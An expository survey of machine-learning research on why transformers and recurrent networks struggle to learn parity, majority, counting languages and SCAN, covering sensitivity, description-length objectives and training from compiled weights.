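The same transformer failed on the parity of all the bits, even for eight-bit strings. That task has no hidden subset, so the variance bound does not explain the failure. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) offers an explanation that depends on the architecture.

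The average sensitivity of a function is the number of input bits whose flip would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. Flipping any bit changes the parity of the whole string, so the average sensitivity of parity at length n is n. A majority changes only when the vote is as close as possible. Of the eight strings of three bits, six are split two to one, and in each of these a flip of either of the two majority bits changes the result. The average is 12/8 = 1.5. For any odd n it is

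n · C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2ⁿ⁻¹ ≈ √(2n/π)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. At n = 101, majority has an average sensitivity of about 8, compared with 101 for parity.

Hahn and Rofin relate this to sharpness, which they define as the average squared change in the output after a small random nudge to all the weights. They prove that for a transformer that answers +1 or −1 and whose vectors are long compared with its number of layers, sharpness on very long inputs is at least the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, minus a small term. For parity, this bound is nearly 1, however small the nudge. A network that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1, so the nudge does about as much damage as replacing the network with a constant. For majority, the bound shrinks towards zero as n grows.

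With weights of a fixed size, any transformer that computes parity on long inputs must use layer normalisation to amplify tiny differences, as Chiang and Cholak's construction does. A small random change to the weights usually alters the spread of values in the vectors being normalised enough to destroy this amplification, so the network computes a much less sensitive function. The fragility of Chiang and Cholak's construction is therefore unavoidable.

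Weights that compute parity are therefore isolated. Random starting weights are very unlikely to land near them, and the surrounding weights compute something else. Training is thus likely to miss them, but the theorem describes only the shape of the loss, not the path of training, as the paper acknowledges. It also covers only encoders, in which every position can read every other, and only in the limit of long inputs.

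In experiments at lengths from 4 to 30, the trained encoders' sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Averaged over 39 successful runs at length 25, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded the failed runs, so we can't calculate a success rate from these 39, but they show that training can find 25-bit parity. Altabaa and colleagues' failure at eight bits must therefore be partly due to their particular procedure. Their transformer read only earlier positions and used a different position encoding, and either difference might matter.

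Sensitivity also helps predict which solution training finds when several fit the data. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labeled by a random function, and then had the transformers label all 1,024. The learned functions were less sensitive than the original random functions. New transformers trained to compute the learned functions also had lower sharpness than those trained to compute the original ones.

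### A theorem about majority that fails

Majority has low average sensitivity, and Altabaa and colleagues' transformers learned it and extended it to longer inputs. Yet *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) claims that gradient descent cannot learn it. Its theorem concerns the majority of a hidden subset of k out of d bits, with k proportional to d. According to the theorem, every differentiable model still has a mean squared error close to 1 after any polynomial number of gradient steps, which is no better than always answering 0.

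The experiments used the majority of all the bits, so the transformers had no subset to find. The theorem instead averages over a random choice of subset and allows errors in the gradient. The theorem is false even in its own setting, so these differences do not reconcile it with the experiments.

When the target is the majority of 15 hidden bits out of 30, each hidden bit agrees with the target on about 60% of inputs, and every other bit agrees on exactly half. Suppose a linear model, f = w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀x₃₀, starts with all weights at zero. One gradient step of size 1 on half the squared error sets the weight of each hidden bit to 0.21 and leaves the others at zero. The sign of f then matches the majority on every input, and the mean squared error is 0.34. For larger subsets, the mean squared error approaches 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. If half of the bits are always in the subset, the part of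 the gradient that reveals the subset does not shrink as the total number of bits grows, so small errors in the gradient cannot hide it.

The proof adapts Kim and Suzuki's argument for parity but keeps steps that are valid only for parity. It treats the product of two different majorities as a fair coin flip, which would make them uncorrelated, but the majority of bits 1, 2 and 3 equals that of bits 1, 2 and 4 on three quarters of all inputs. It also relates a subset's majority to that of the remaining bits by an identity that holds only for parities. The definition of an approximate gradient is also backwards, because it replaces the true gradient with the average one when the two are far apart. This makes the error large where the theorem requires it to be small.

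The solution training finds for majority may still differ from the textbook one. *What Transformers Learn*, an individual researcher's write-up, compares trained models with a hand-built construction that spreads attention evenly over the input. Training with soft attention consistently produced a different mechanism, which clusters tokens by identity.

### Supplying the intermediate steps

Intermediate supervision can make even large hidden parities learnable. Kim and Suzuki split the parity of k bits, where k is a power of 2, into a tree of two-bit parities. For four bits, the network generates the product of one pair, then the product of the other pair, then the product of those two results. Their one-layer transformer averages the tokens it attends to and applies a fixed function φ with φ(0) = −1 and φ(±1) = 1. If it attends equally to two tokens a and b, it outputs their product, because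 the average is ±1 when they match and 0 when they differ.

During training, the network receives the correct answer to every step, along with the correct earlier steps as input (teacher forcing). Each step is then a search for a pair of earlier tokens. With 16 hidden bits out of 30, the last step has 44 earlier tokens and so 946 possible pairs, compared with about 145 million possible subsets of 16 bits.

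The gradient now carries a usable signal. Suppose attention starts out uniform over M tokens, and let z be the average of those tokens. Apart from a term shared by all tokens, the gradient on the attention to token j depends approximately on the average of (ab)·xⱼ·z over inputs. This average is 1/M if xⱼ is a or b, and zero otherwise. The signal therefore shrinks only polynomially as the input grows, and Kim and Suzuki prove that a single gradient update is enough to learn any such parity. Without teacher forcing, the network must build on its own earlier outputs. Training then takes a logarithmic number of updates, provided that extra data are used to check the intermediate steps and a filter blocks uninformative ones.

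The steps solve two problems here, and supervision is responsible for solving only one of them. If φ rises steadily on either side of zero, a single pass of this small network cannot compute the parity of four bits with any attention weights. The average with two bits on lies between the averages with one and three bits on, so φ would have to be low at both ends and high in the middle, which it cannot be. Running the network repeatedly removes this representational limit. But Kim and Suzuki's impossibility theorem covers any differentiable model trained only on final answers, as long as its gradients stay polynomially bounded. Under that condition, the theorem also covers the repeated network. Since that network can represent the parity, the remaining obstacle is a search failure, which supervising the steps removes.

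Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had seen a similar effect with images. Each input was a set of k small pictures of a line, and the target was whether the number of lines sloping one way was even or odd. They trained one version of the network for 20,000 steps on the final answer alone, and another for 2,500 steps on the final answer and a label for each picture. The version without picture labels learned much more slowly, and for larger k it made no visible progress.

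Intermediate steps also help a network compute the parity of a whole string. The network can keep a running parity, computing each new value from only the previous value and the next bit, so the sensitivity of each step does not grow with the string's length. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to do this, its sharpness stayed low even at lengths of about 300.

With one layer, the intermediate steps may again help the network represent a solution as well as find one. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) describes it as an open question whether a one-layer transformer can compute parity in a single pass. With steps and teacher forcing, one layer is enough, and *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent finds a solution. The paper also gives a way to compute parity without training on it. The transformer is trained on an easier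 task, equivalent to checking whether a string's first and last symbols match, and is then applied repeatedly to compute the parity.

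## Starting training from weights that are already correct

After a failed training run, it is often unclear whether the optimiser failed to find a correct solution or whether training on the objective would have moved the network away from one. To tell these apart, researchers can build a network that computes the target exactly, train it from those weights, and check whether it still computes the target afterwards. Building such a network used to be slow manual work, but Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) that a language model can now write exact weights for many small networks.

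### What each outcome means

If the network keeps computing the target, the solution is stable under that training procedure, so the difficulty is reaching it from random weights. But some networks pass this test trivially. The three-bit counting network has zero error on all eight inputs, so without a penalty its gradient is zero and training doesn't change its weights. Changing the weights slightly before training gives a fairer test.

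A very small step size also keeps a network in place. In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (2026), a network started from weights that gave the right optimum, then drifted away under Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. A smaller step size reduced the drift, but the paper points out that this only preserved a supplied optimum. A network that returns to its starting weights after they are changed slightly may still be in a local minimum, with a lower objective at other weights.

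If training moves the weights away from the correct ones while the objective falls, the objective is lower elsewhere, and a better optimiser would move away too. Checking this requires tracking the whole objective, not just the data loss. Suppose we start from the counting network and add a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights. The data contribute nothing to the gradient at first, so the first step, with learning rate η, multiplies every weight by 1 − 2ηλ. The outputs shrink a little and the data loss rises from zero, but the objective falls. Someone who plotted only the data loss would wrongly blame the optimiser. The shrunken network also still counts, so a change in the weights does not by itself mean that the network has lost the algorithm.

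If the network moves away from the correct weights while the objective rises, the cause is the step size η or the noise in the gradient. Along a direction with curvature c, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηc, so the distance shrinks only if η is below 2/c. With c = 50 and η = 0.05, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots the minimum and ends 1.5 times as far away on the other side. *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD* (2023) proves that estimating the gradient from smaller batches can only lower the limit on η. In *The alignment property of SGD noise* (2022), networks at sharp minima were stable when every step used all the data, but left those minima after about ten steps with small batches.

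In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, Lehmann (2026) took small game-playing networks whose weights language models had written and trained them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The first update removed most of their success. A random update of the same size did too, which suggests that the size of the step was enough to cause the damage, whatever direction the objective favoured.

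### A counter built by hand

Most of the evidence from this test concerns counting. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) studies the language aⁿbⁿ, in which each string is n a's followed by n b's. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next symbol. After an a, another a follows with probability 0.7 and the first b with probability 0.3. The rest of the string is fixed after the first b, but the network has to count the a's to predict where the string ends.

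They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory vector from one symbol to the next. It updates each entry c of the memory by

new c = f × c + i × g

where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. Following a recipe from Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, they used weights of 127 to push both gates to 1 and to make g equal 1 on an a and −1 on a b. One memory entry then holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and the string ends when this reaches zero. The network has only three memory entries. It was correct on every string up to n = 1,500, and the construction works for any n.

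Lan and colleagues then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalties and several other settings. The training strings for the network they kept went up to n = 21. They chose it because it had the lowest loss on validation strings from n = 22 to n = 71. It handled every string up to n = 72, one more than the longest validation string, but at n = 73 it predicted the end of the string one b too early. One memory entry counted imprecisely and drifted below zero towards the end of the string.

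A counter has to be exact to work at every length. If f were 0.999 instead of 1, an a from 1,000 steps earlier would count for only 0.37. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023) derived the necessary and sufficient conditions for exact counting in a single linear cell, and found that standard training generally does not produce cells that meet them. More training does not seem to help much. Even after longer training, none of the LSTMs in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) recognised any of the very long test sequences.

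Lan and colleagues varied the weights around each network along two random directions and recorded the lowest objective they found, rather than training from the hand-built weights. L1 penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the weights and L2 penalizes the sum of their squares, both with a coefficient of 0.1 here.

| Objective | Near the hand-built LSTM | Near the best trained LSTM | Near the best LSTM trained without early stopping |
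|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Data loss + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Data loss + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

Early stopping ends training when the validation loss stops improving. Near the network trained without early stopping, the data loss is slightly lower than the hand-built network's, but accuracy on the predictable symbols is only 65.0%, compared with 77.3% for the best trained network. So an optimiser that minimised the data loss perfectly would not choose the exact counter.

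Both penalties are much lower for the trained networks, partly because Lan and colleagues built the counter with weights of 127. These are larger than necessary, since a gate input of about 18 already produces an output that rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Using 18 would cut the counter's L1 penalty to about a sixth and its L2 penalty to about a fiftieth, but both would still be higher than for the trained networks.

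### Minimum description length

The last row of the table uses a different objective. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, chooses the hypothesis H that minimises

|H| + |D:H|

For a network, |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network, and |D:H| is the number of bits needed to write down the data using the network. If the network gives the next symbol probability q, encoding that symbol takes −log₂ q bits, so |D:H| is the usual data loss summed over all symbols. A perfect predictor needs 2.94 bits for an average aⁿbⁿ string, because the choice after each a takes 0.88 bits to encode and there are 3.33 such choices on average.

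Lan and colleagues measure |H| by writing each weight as a fraction and encoding its sign, numerator and denominator. In this code, 3/10 takes 15 bits and 31/100 takes 27. |H| penalises weights that take many digits to specify, while L1 and L2 penalise large weights. The difference matters because a network can memorise chance patterns in its training data using weights that are small but very precise.

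For example, suppose one weight stores the probability that a b follows an a. The true value is 0.3, but in the training data a b followed 310 of 1,000 a's. The data loss is lowest at 0.31, so training on data loss alone moves the weight away from the true value. Moving from 3/10 to 31/100 shortens |D:H| by only a third of a bit and lengthens |H| by 12 bits, so MDL keeps 3/10. It would switch to 31/100 only if the same proportion held over about 35,000 a's.

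Lan and colleagues' results show the same trade-off. Encoding their 950 training strings takes about 2,800 bits with either network. Encoding the weights takes roughly 1,100 bits for the hand-built network and 3,100 for the trained one, so nearly all of the difference in total bits comes from |H|.

### Six languages and four objectives

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, ran actual searches from correct networks, for six languages:

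- aⁿbⁿ, which requires one counter
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which requires two
- Dyck-1, the balanced strings of one type of bracket
- Dyck-2, the same with two types
- nested sums such as ((1+1)+1)
- a toy fragment of English, with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

For each language they had a small recurrent network, which they call the golden network, that solves the task. Solving it means matching the true probability of every next symbol, which is stricter than predicting the most likely symbol. They built the networks for sums and toy English by hand. Those for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1 came from searches that minimised description length.

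The first experiment used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to copies of the networks in a population and tends to keep the copies with a lower objective, so it needs no gradient. A change could add or remove units and connections, alter a weight or bias, or replace a unit's activation function. The initial population contained one golden network among random ones. Abudy and colleagues ran this search with MDL, with L1, with L2, and with data loss alone. For data loss alone, they capped |H| at three times the golden network's value to stop networks from growing indefinitely.

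The table shows how far each final network's data loss was from the best achievable value, first on the training data and then on the test data. A negative training figure means that the network fits chance patterns in the training data.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | −0.2% / 0.1% | −2.2% / 0.2% | −1.1% / 11.4% | −2.8% / 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% / 0.0% | −0.1% / 0.1% | −0.5% / 3.2% | −1.6% / 0.6% |
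| Dyck-1 | 0.0% / 0.1% | −3.6% / 7.5% | −4.2% / 10.7% | −2.5% / 15.1% |
| Dyck-2 | 0.4% / 2.0% | −5.3% / 16.1% | −5.9% / 21.3% | −6.1% / 12.5% |
| Nested sums | 0.0% / −0.4% | −1.6% / 1.0% | −0.8% / 1.4% | −4.0% / 7.0% |
| Toy English | 0.0% / 2.0% | −1.0% / 12.6% | −1.3% / 21.0% | −4.0% / 39.4% |

The search started from a perfect solution, but without MDL it replaced that solution with networks that scored better on its objective. All 18 networks selected this way fit the training data better than the true probabilities do, but fit the test data worse.

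The percentages can hide serious errors because the test weights each string by its probability. In aⁿbⁿ, a string with n = 50 has a probability of less than one in a hundred million, so a network could fail on all long strings with almost no effect on its score. Giving zero probability to a symbol that can legally come next is a clearer sign of a broken rule. Of the 18 networks selected without MDL, 16 made this error, as did one of the six selected by MDL. The error makes the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with 10⁻¹⁰, which gives a loss of 33 bits.

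The one MDL network with this error was for toy English, so MDL does not always preserve a perfect solution. On Dyck-2, MDL replaced the golden network, which takes 579 bits to describe, with a 327-bit network that needs 9 more bits to encode the training data. With 500 training strings, the shorter description outweighed those 9 bits, but the new network is 2% worse on the test data. MDL kept the golden networks for the three counting languages, which is unsurprising because earlier MDL searches had produced them. The hand-built networks are a fairer test. MDL replaced both with networks less than half as long to describe, one slightly better than the original on the test data and one slightly worse.

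In the second experiment, the genetic algorithm could change only weights and biases, and every network in the initial population was golden. The damage almost disappeared for the three counting languages, where no test loss was more than 1.3% above the best value. It remained large for toy English, where test loss was 12.7% above the best value with L1, 39.3% with L2 and 38.4% without a penalty, compared with 0.8% with MDL.

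### Changing the search and keeping the objective

These experiments used genetic search, so they do not yet show what gradient descent would do. The two methods have different weaknesses. Gradient descent can stall in flat regions, while a genetic algorithm compares whole networks and can jump across them. If only one of them leaves the golden network under a given objective, that method is the likely cause. If both leave, and both reach a lower value of the objective, the objective is the cause. The genetic experiments also tested the reverse, by keeping the search and changing the penalty. (A change to the exponent in the loss can also alter which solution wins.)

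In the third experiment, Abudy and colleagues ran gradient descent from golden weights on the three counting languages, whose golden networks had smooth enough activation functions. Without a penalty, the training loss fell in all three cases, by between 0.2 and 2.9 bits out of about 1,500, and the test loss rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. The golden weights again did not minimize the objective, but the changes in loss were tiny. Gradient descent may have fitted the probabilities to the sample, as in the example with 3/10, and left the counter intact.

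With an L1 or L2 penalty, test loss rose by up to 4.2 percentage points, but the training data loss also rose in five of the six runs. The penalised counting network showed that data loss can rise while the objective falls. The reported figures leave out the penalties, so they do not confirm that this happened here. The main evidence against standard objectives therefore comes from the genetic searches, and gradient descent adds weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

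The comparison doesn't include gradient descent on MDL because the objective has no useful slope. Changing a weight slightly, from 3/10 to 3,001/10,000, makes |H| jump. The searches also always started with a golden network, so they show which solutions are kept under an objective, not which ones a search would find. An earlier MDL search had failed to find a perfect network for Dyck-2. All of these results come from small recurrent networks, with one random seed per setting.

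### A suitable objective with a failed search

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried the missing combination with a smooth version of description length. They replaced each weight with a probability distribution over its possible values. A weight takes more bits to describe if it must be precise or if its value is unusual, and the total number of bits changes smoothly enough for gradient descent.

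They tested this objective on parity with a 42-layer transformer. A compiler supplied weights that keep a running parity and process one bit per layer. The training strings had up to 20 bits, and the test strings had 21 to 40.

| Starting weights and optimiser | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training data | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 870 | 0 | 100% |
| Random, Adam | 2.8 million | 236 | 60.4% |
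| Random, plain stochastic gradient descent | 2.4 million | 158,000 | 49.6% |

Starting from random weights, Adam reached 100% accuracy on the training strings, so training accuracy alone would not have revealed a problem. But the objective is about 3,000 times lower at the compiled weights, so training failed to find a much better solution that the network can represent. The same architecture trained on data loss alone scored 56.4% on longer strings, so the better objective helped very little. In a smaller network, Shaw and colleagues found a possible reason. The low-objective solution requires weights clustered around several values, but training merged these clusters into one.

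### Stable solutions that training does not find

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, started from networks that ordinary training had produced and moved them to other solutions. Their method measures how far the outputs have changed from those at the original weights w₀:

D(w) = ½ E‖f(x; w) − f(x; w₀)‖²

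Both D and its gradient are zero at w₀, so after a small move d, D is approximately ½ dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The directions in which H is almost zero form its approximate null space. These directions are called flat because moving along them barely changes the outputs. The method takes a small step in a flat direction, corrects the outputs with a few gradient steps on D, and recalculates the flat directions as it goes. Researchers can also steer it towards flat directions that change a chosen property.

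They applied it to recurrent networks with 64 units that remember the latest signal on each of three channels. Each signal is +1 or −1, so there are eight possible memory states. Ordinary training stored each state as a fixed point, an internal state that does not change until a new signal arrives. The moved networks were still more than 99.9% accurate, but some worked differently inside. In one, the fixed points had disappeared, and the internal state kept drifting within one of eight regions while the output stayed the same. Another walk concentrated the computation so that 11 of the 64 units were enough for perfect accuracy.

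Huang and colleagues then resumed training from the steered networks for 8,000 steps of plain stochastic gradient descent. The loss fell further, but the weights moved only a short distance. The networks kept the properties steering had given them and came no closer to the original solution. But ten networks trained from new random weights all had internal representations close to the original's. Ordinary training therefore repeatedly reached similar solutions, even though quite different ones nearby were also stable.

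However, the stability test was fairly easy to pass. It used plain gradient descent, which takes small steps where the loss is already close to zero, while the original training used Adam. A random starting network moved much further under the same procedure, but it also had a much larger loss to reduce. Nudging the weights and then training with Adam would show more clearly whether the alternative solutions are stable under the procedure that failed to find them.

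## Training on the steps of a compiled program

Starting from correct weights shows whether training keeps a solution, but not why training from random weights fails to find it. To help explain that failure, if the correct weights were compiled from a program, researchers can run the program on the training inputs, record the value of every variable at every step, and train a network with random weights to reproduce those values. The network then only has to learn to carry out the steps, not discover them.

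### From a program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. A "select" operation marks which positions each position reads, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values at those positions. Together they correspond to an attention head. Elementwise operations, which correspond to the ReLU network, change the values at each position separately. A RASP program shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task, but it does not give the weights.

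The compiler comes from *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023). It lists the values each variable can take and reserves separate entries for that variable in the transformer's vectors. It then turns each operation into an attention head or a small ReLU network and places these in layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on.

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the group behind the description-length experiment on parity, added loops. All layers have the same weights, so the network can repeat a step as often as the input requires. ALTA also stores a list of rules in the ReLU network, whereas Tracr stores a table of all combinations of values. Checking whether five letters form one of 1,000 known words takes 26⁵, or about 12 million, hidden units with a table, but only 1,000 with a list of rules.

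### A parity program, layer by layer

ALTA's first example computes a running parity. Each position stores a parity, which starts as its own bit, and a flag for whether it is done. Only the first position starts as done. In every layer, two attention heads fetch the left neighbour's parity and flag. If the left neighbour is done and the current position is not, the current position replaces its parity with the combined parity of its own value and its neighbour's, and sets its flag to done.

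On the input 1, 0, 1, the stored values change as follows.

| | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, done | 0, not done | 1, not done |
| After layer 1 | 1, done | 1, done | 1, not done |
| After layer 2 | 1, done | 1, done | 0, done |

In layer 1, the second position combines its 0 with the 1 on its left and gets 1. The third position needs this result, which isn't available until layer 1 ends. In layer 2, the third position combines its own 1 with the second position's new 1 and gets 0, which is correct because the string has two 1s. A string of n bits takes n − 1 layers.

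The compiled weights give each possible value of a variable its own entry in the vector. The entry is 1 if the variable has that value and 0 otherwise. Each position also stores its own number and its left neighbour's number. When one position attends to another, the attention score is 100 if the other position's number matches the stored left neighbour's number and 0 otherwise, so almost all the attention goes to the left neighbour.

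One hidden unit handles the case where the position is not done, its neighbour is done, and both parities are 1. It adds the four entries for these conditions and a bias of −3, so it equals 1 if all four hold and 0 otherwise (ALTA caps its ReLU units at 1). Its output weights subtract 1 from the entry for "parity is 1" and add 1 to the entry for "parity is 0". Seven such units carry out the whole program, and four of them only erase the fetched values to make room for the next layer's.

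### Training on recorded values

To train on the program's steps, Shaw and colleagues record the vectors that enter and leave the ReLU network at every position and layer. They then train a new ReLU network to turn each input vector into the right output vector. The compiler supplies all the other weights, including those for attention.

If the resulting transformer works on new inputs, the ReLU network can learn the steps when given labels for them, and ordinary training probably failed because it did not find the steps. If the transformer still fails, the cause must be something the extra labels do not fix, such as the position encoding or gaps in the training data.

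Weiss and colleagues tried an early form of this test. They trained transformers on three tasks with an extra loss that rewarded the attention patterns of their RASP programs, and the transformers exceeded 99% accuracy on all three. On the hardest task, listing symbols in order of frequency, the best of four networks trained only on answers reached 96%.

### Three ways to compute parity

Shaw and colleagues compared three parity programs. Two are sequential, like the example above. The "absolute" version finds the left neighbour by its position number, while the "relative" version always reads one place to the left. The third program, "sum and modulo", needs only one layer. An attention head counts the 1s, and the ReLU network looks up whether that count is odd.

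The training strings had up to 20 bits and the test strings up to 40, with roughly equal numbers of examples for each count of 1s. For comparison, the team trained eight transformers on final answers alone. These had 8 or 40 layers, shared or separate weights, and relative or absolute positions.

| Training signal | Up to 20 bits | More than 20 bits | More than 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of the relative sequential program | 100% | 100% | 100% |
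| Steps of the absolute sequential program | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Steps of sum and modulo | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Answers only, relative positions (four networks) | 100% | 54–65% | 48–52% |
| Answers only, absolute positions (four networks) | 100% | 49–52% | 50–52% |

The two sequential programs use the same rule, so the gap between them comes from the position encoding. The network was not trained on position numbers above 20. Sum and modulo has a similar problem with counts. It works on a long string with few 1s, but its ReLU network was not trained on counts above 20.

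The networks with relative positions that were trained only on answers broke down at the same point as sum and modulo. On strings with somewhat more than 20 ones, they gave the same answer regardless of the count, so their accuracy swung between 0 and 100% as the count alternated between even and odd. But the resemblance is only partial. The table implies that about 44% of the longer strings had more than 20 ones, so these networks must have scored only about 58% to 75% on the rest, where sum and modulo is almost always right.

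One of the eight networks had 40 layers, shared weights and relative positions, which is enough to run the sequential program on every test string. (The compiled weights leave out layer normalisation, but this is unlikely to matter much.) The trained network scored 54% on the longer strings. It answered every short string correctly, so the training data did not rule out its solution, and something else led training to that solution instead of the sequential one. A preference for fewer rules doesn't explain this, because the sequential program has seven rules, while the sum-and-modulo program has 31 when cut down to what the training data need. Shaw and colleagues suggest that training favours programs that need fewer layers.

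### Rules that the data never trigger

A set of rules is minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change what the rules do on some training example. A program with a rule that the training data never trigger is not minimal, and the data cannot determine the weights for that rule.

Suppose we train the network on the steps of sum and modulo, using only strings with at most two 1s. The stored parity starts at 0, and one of the rules is "if the count is 3 and the parity is 0, set the parity to 1". The hidden unit for this rule outputs 0 on every training string, so its output weights of −1 and 1 could take any values without affecting the training error. A penalty on the weights would shrink them to zero. The network would then wrongly answer 0 for every string with three 1s, but would still answer correctly for a 100-bit string with a single 1.

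The recorded steps never include a count of 3, so a better optimiser would not help. More data would help, but each new odd count needs its own examples. The relative sequential program needs far less data, because the two strings 10 and 11 are enough to trigger all seven of its rules.

Shaw and colleagues prove two theorems about training on recorded steps with an L1 penalty. The first is that if the rules are minimal and the penalty's coefficient is below 1, any small change to a single compiled weight makes the objective worse. This does not guarantee that training will find those weights. The second is that if the rules are not minimal, some single weight can change without making the objective worse.

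The second theorem is correct for rules that never fire, but not always for rules with an unnecessary condition. Reducing only the weight for that condition lowers the hidden unit's output whenever the rule fires, so the error rises. If the bias rises by the same amount, the outputs on the training data stay the same and the penalty falls, so the data still do not determine these weights. This does not affect the experiments, which removed only rules that never fired.

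This gives a test that needs no training. Researchers delete the rules and position numbers that the program never uses on the training data, then check whether the reduced program still works on the test data. For all three parity programs, the reduced version failed on the same kinds of string as the network trained on its steps. ALTA's program for adding two numbers passes the test, because sums of numbers with up to three digits are enough to determine its rules for numbers of any length.

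*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short program in a restricted version of RASP solves the task. It excluded sum and modulo on the intuition that they are too hard to learn. Minimality also gives a reason to exclude them, because the program that uses them is not minimal for any training set with a maximum length. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large network with random weights mixes many computations together. The failure to find the seven-rule parity program is consistent with that doubt.

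### SCAN

SCAN is a benchmark in which a network translates commands into actions. For example, "jump twice and look left" becomes JUMP JUMP LTURN LOOK. The test commands combine familiar words in new ways. One version tests sequences longer than those in training, and three others, called MCD splits, make the combinations in the training and test data as different as possible.

The ALTA program first parses the command. For "jump twice", it puts "jump" on a stack and replaces it with a symbol for a complete phrase, then adds "twice" and replaces both with a single phrase symbol. It records each replacement in a tree, then walks through the tree to write out the actions. The compiled transformer gets every SCAN example right. It can need up to 512 layers, but each layer has fewer than 2,000 hidden units, even though the program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values.

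Shaw and colleagues also trained transformers on the final answers, using encoders and decoders of equal depth, from 2 to 256 layers each. All of them fitted the training data. Test accuracy was 4% to 11% on longer sequences and 1% to 13% on the MCD splits, and adding layers did not improve it.

The minimal version of the program gets every test example right in all four splits, so missing rules in the data should not hinder learning from recorded steps. But the paper doesn't report training on recorded steps for SCAN, so it is unknown whether they would be enough.

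The evidence that training failed to find the algorithm is also weaker than for parity. The construction doesn't establish that the trained transformers could solve SCAN, because it only shows that some transformer can. The trained ones had a different overall design, with vectors of length 128 and only 512 hidden units per layer, probably fewer hidden units than the compiled program uses.

### When the steps are not enough

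In the parity experiments, the compiler supplied the attention weights. Other researchers trained all the weights together and also found that labels for the steps do not make up for an unsuitable position encoding.

In *ORION*, Gokul and Meher (2026) trained transformers on two puzzles. In one, the network predicts which cells of a folded sheet a punch goes through, and in the other, it predicts where marked cells end up after a grid's rows and columns are shifted. Training used one to four folds or shifts, and testing used five to eight. Some networks also had to predict the exact state after each operation. Rotary encoding, in the table, makes attention depend on the distance between positions.

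| Training signal and position encoding | Folding | Grid shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only, absolute | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Answers and states, absolute | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| Answers only, rotary | 65.1% | 57.5% |
| Answers and states, rotary | 66.7% | 59.8% |

Almost all of the improvement on longer programs comes from the change of position encoding, although the abstract attributes it to the state labels. The labels added about two percentage points. In the largest network tested on folding, they added eight, in all five runs.

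Another possible cause is that small errors build up over many steps. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to do arithmetic modulo 23, where each result feeds into later calculations. Training problems had up to 32 values to compute, and test problems up to 128. Networks trained only on answers failed on all but small problems, even within the range of sizes they had trained on.

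A network that repeated one block of layers did much better. It was trained with labels for the values it should have computed after each repetition. The labels taught it the steps, but errors accumulated, so its accuracy declined slowly as the problems grew. The decline was much smaller when the team rounded the network's internal state to definite symbols after each repetition. They then added random errors during training so that the network learned to correct them, and its accuracy became nearly perfect at every problem size tested.

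### Objections to the test

Compiled weights are unlike those of ordinary trained networks. Shaw and colleagues note that their compiler can reach only a small part of weight space. Saldyt and Kambhampati, who compile algorithms into graph networks, note that compiled solutions are sparse, while learned ones are often dense. *InterpBench* (2024) trained transformers to implement the same circuits as Tracr's compiled ones, and the trained weights were distributed much more like those of ordinary networks.

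Lindner and colleagues saw a related effect when they compressed a compiled sorting network into shorter vectors. They froze the original weights, trained only the compression, and penalised any change in each layer's output. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but it stored each item's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled network used a separate entry for each possible position. Training on recorded values would penalise this difference, even though the network still sorts correctly.

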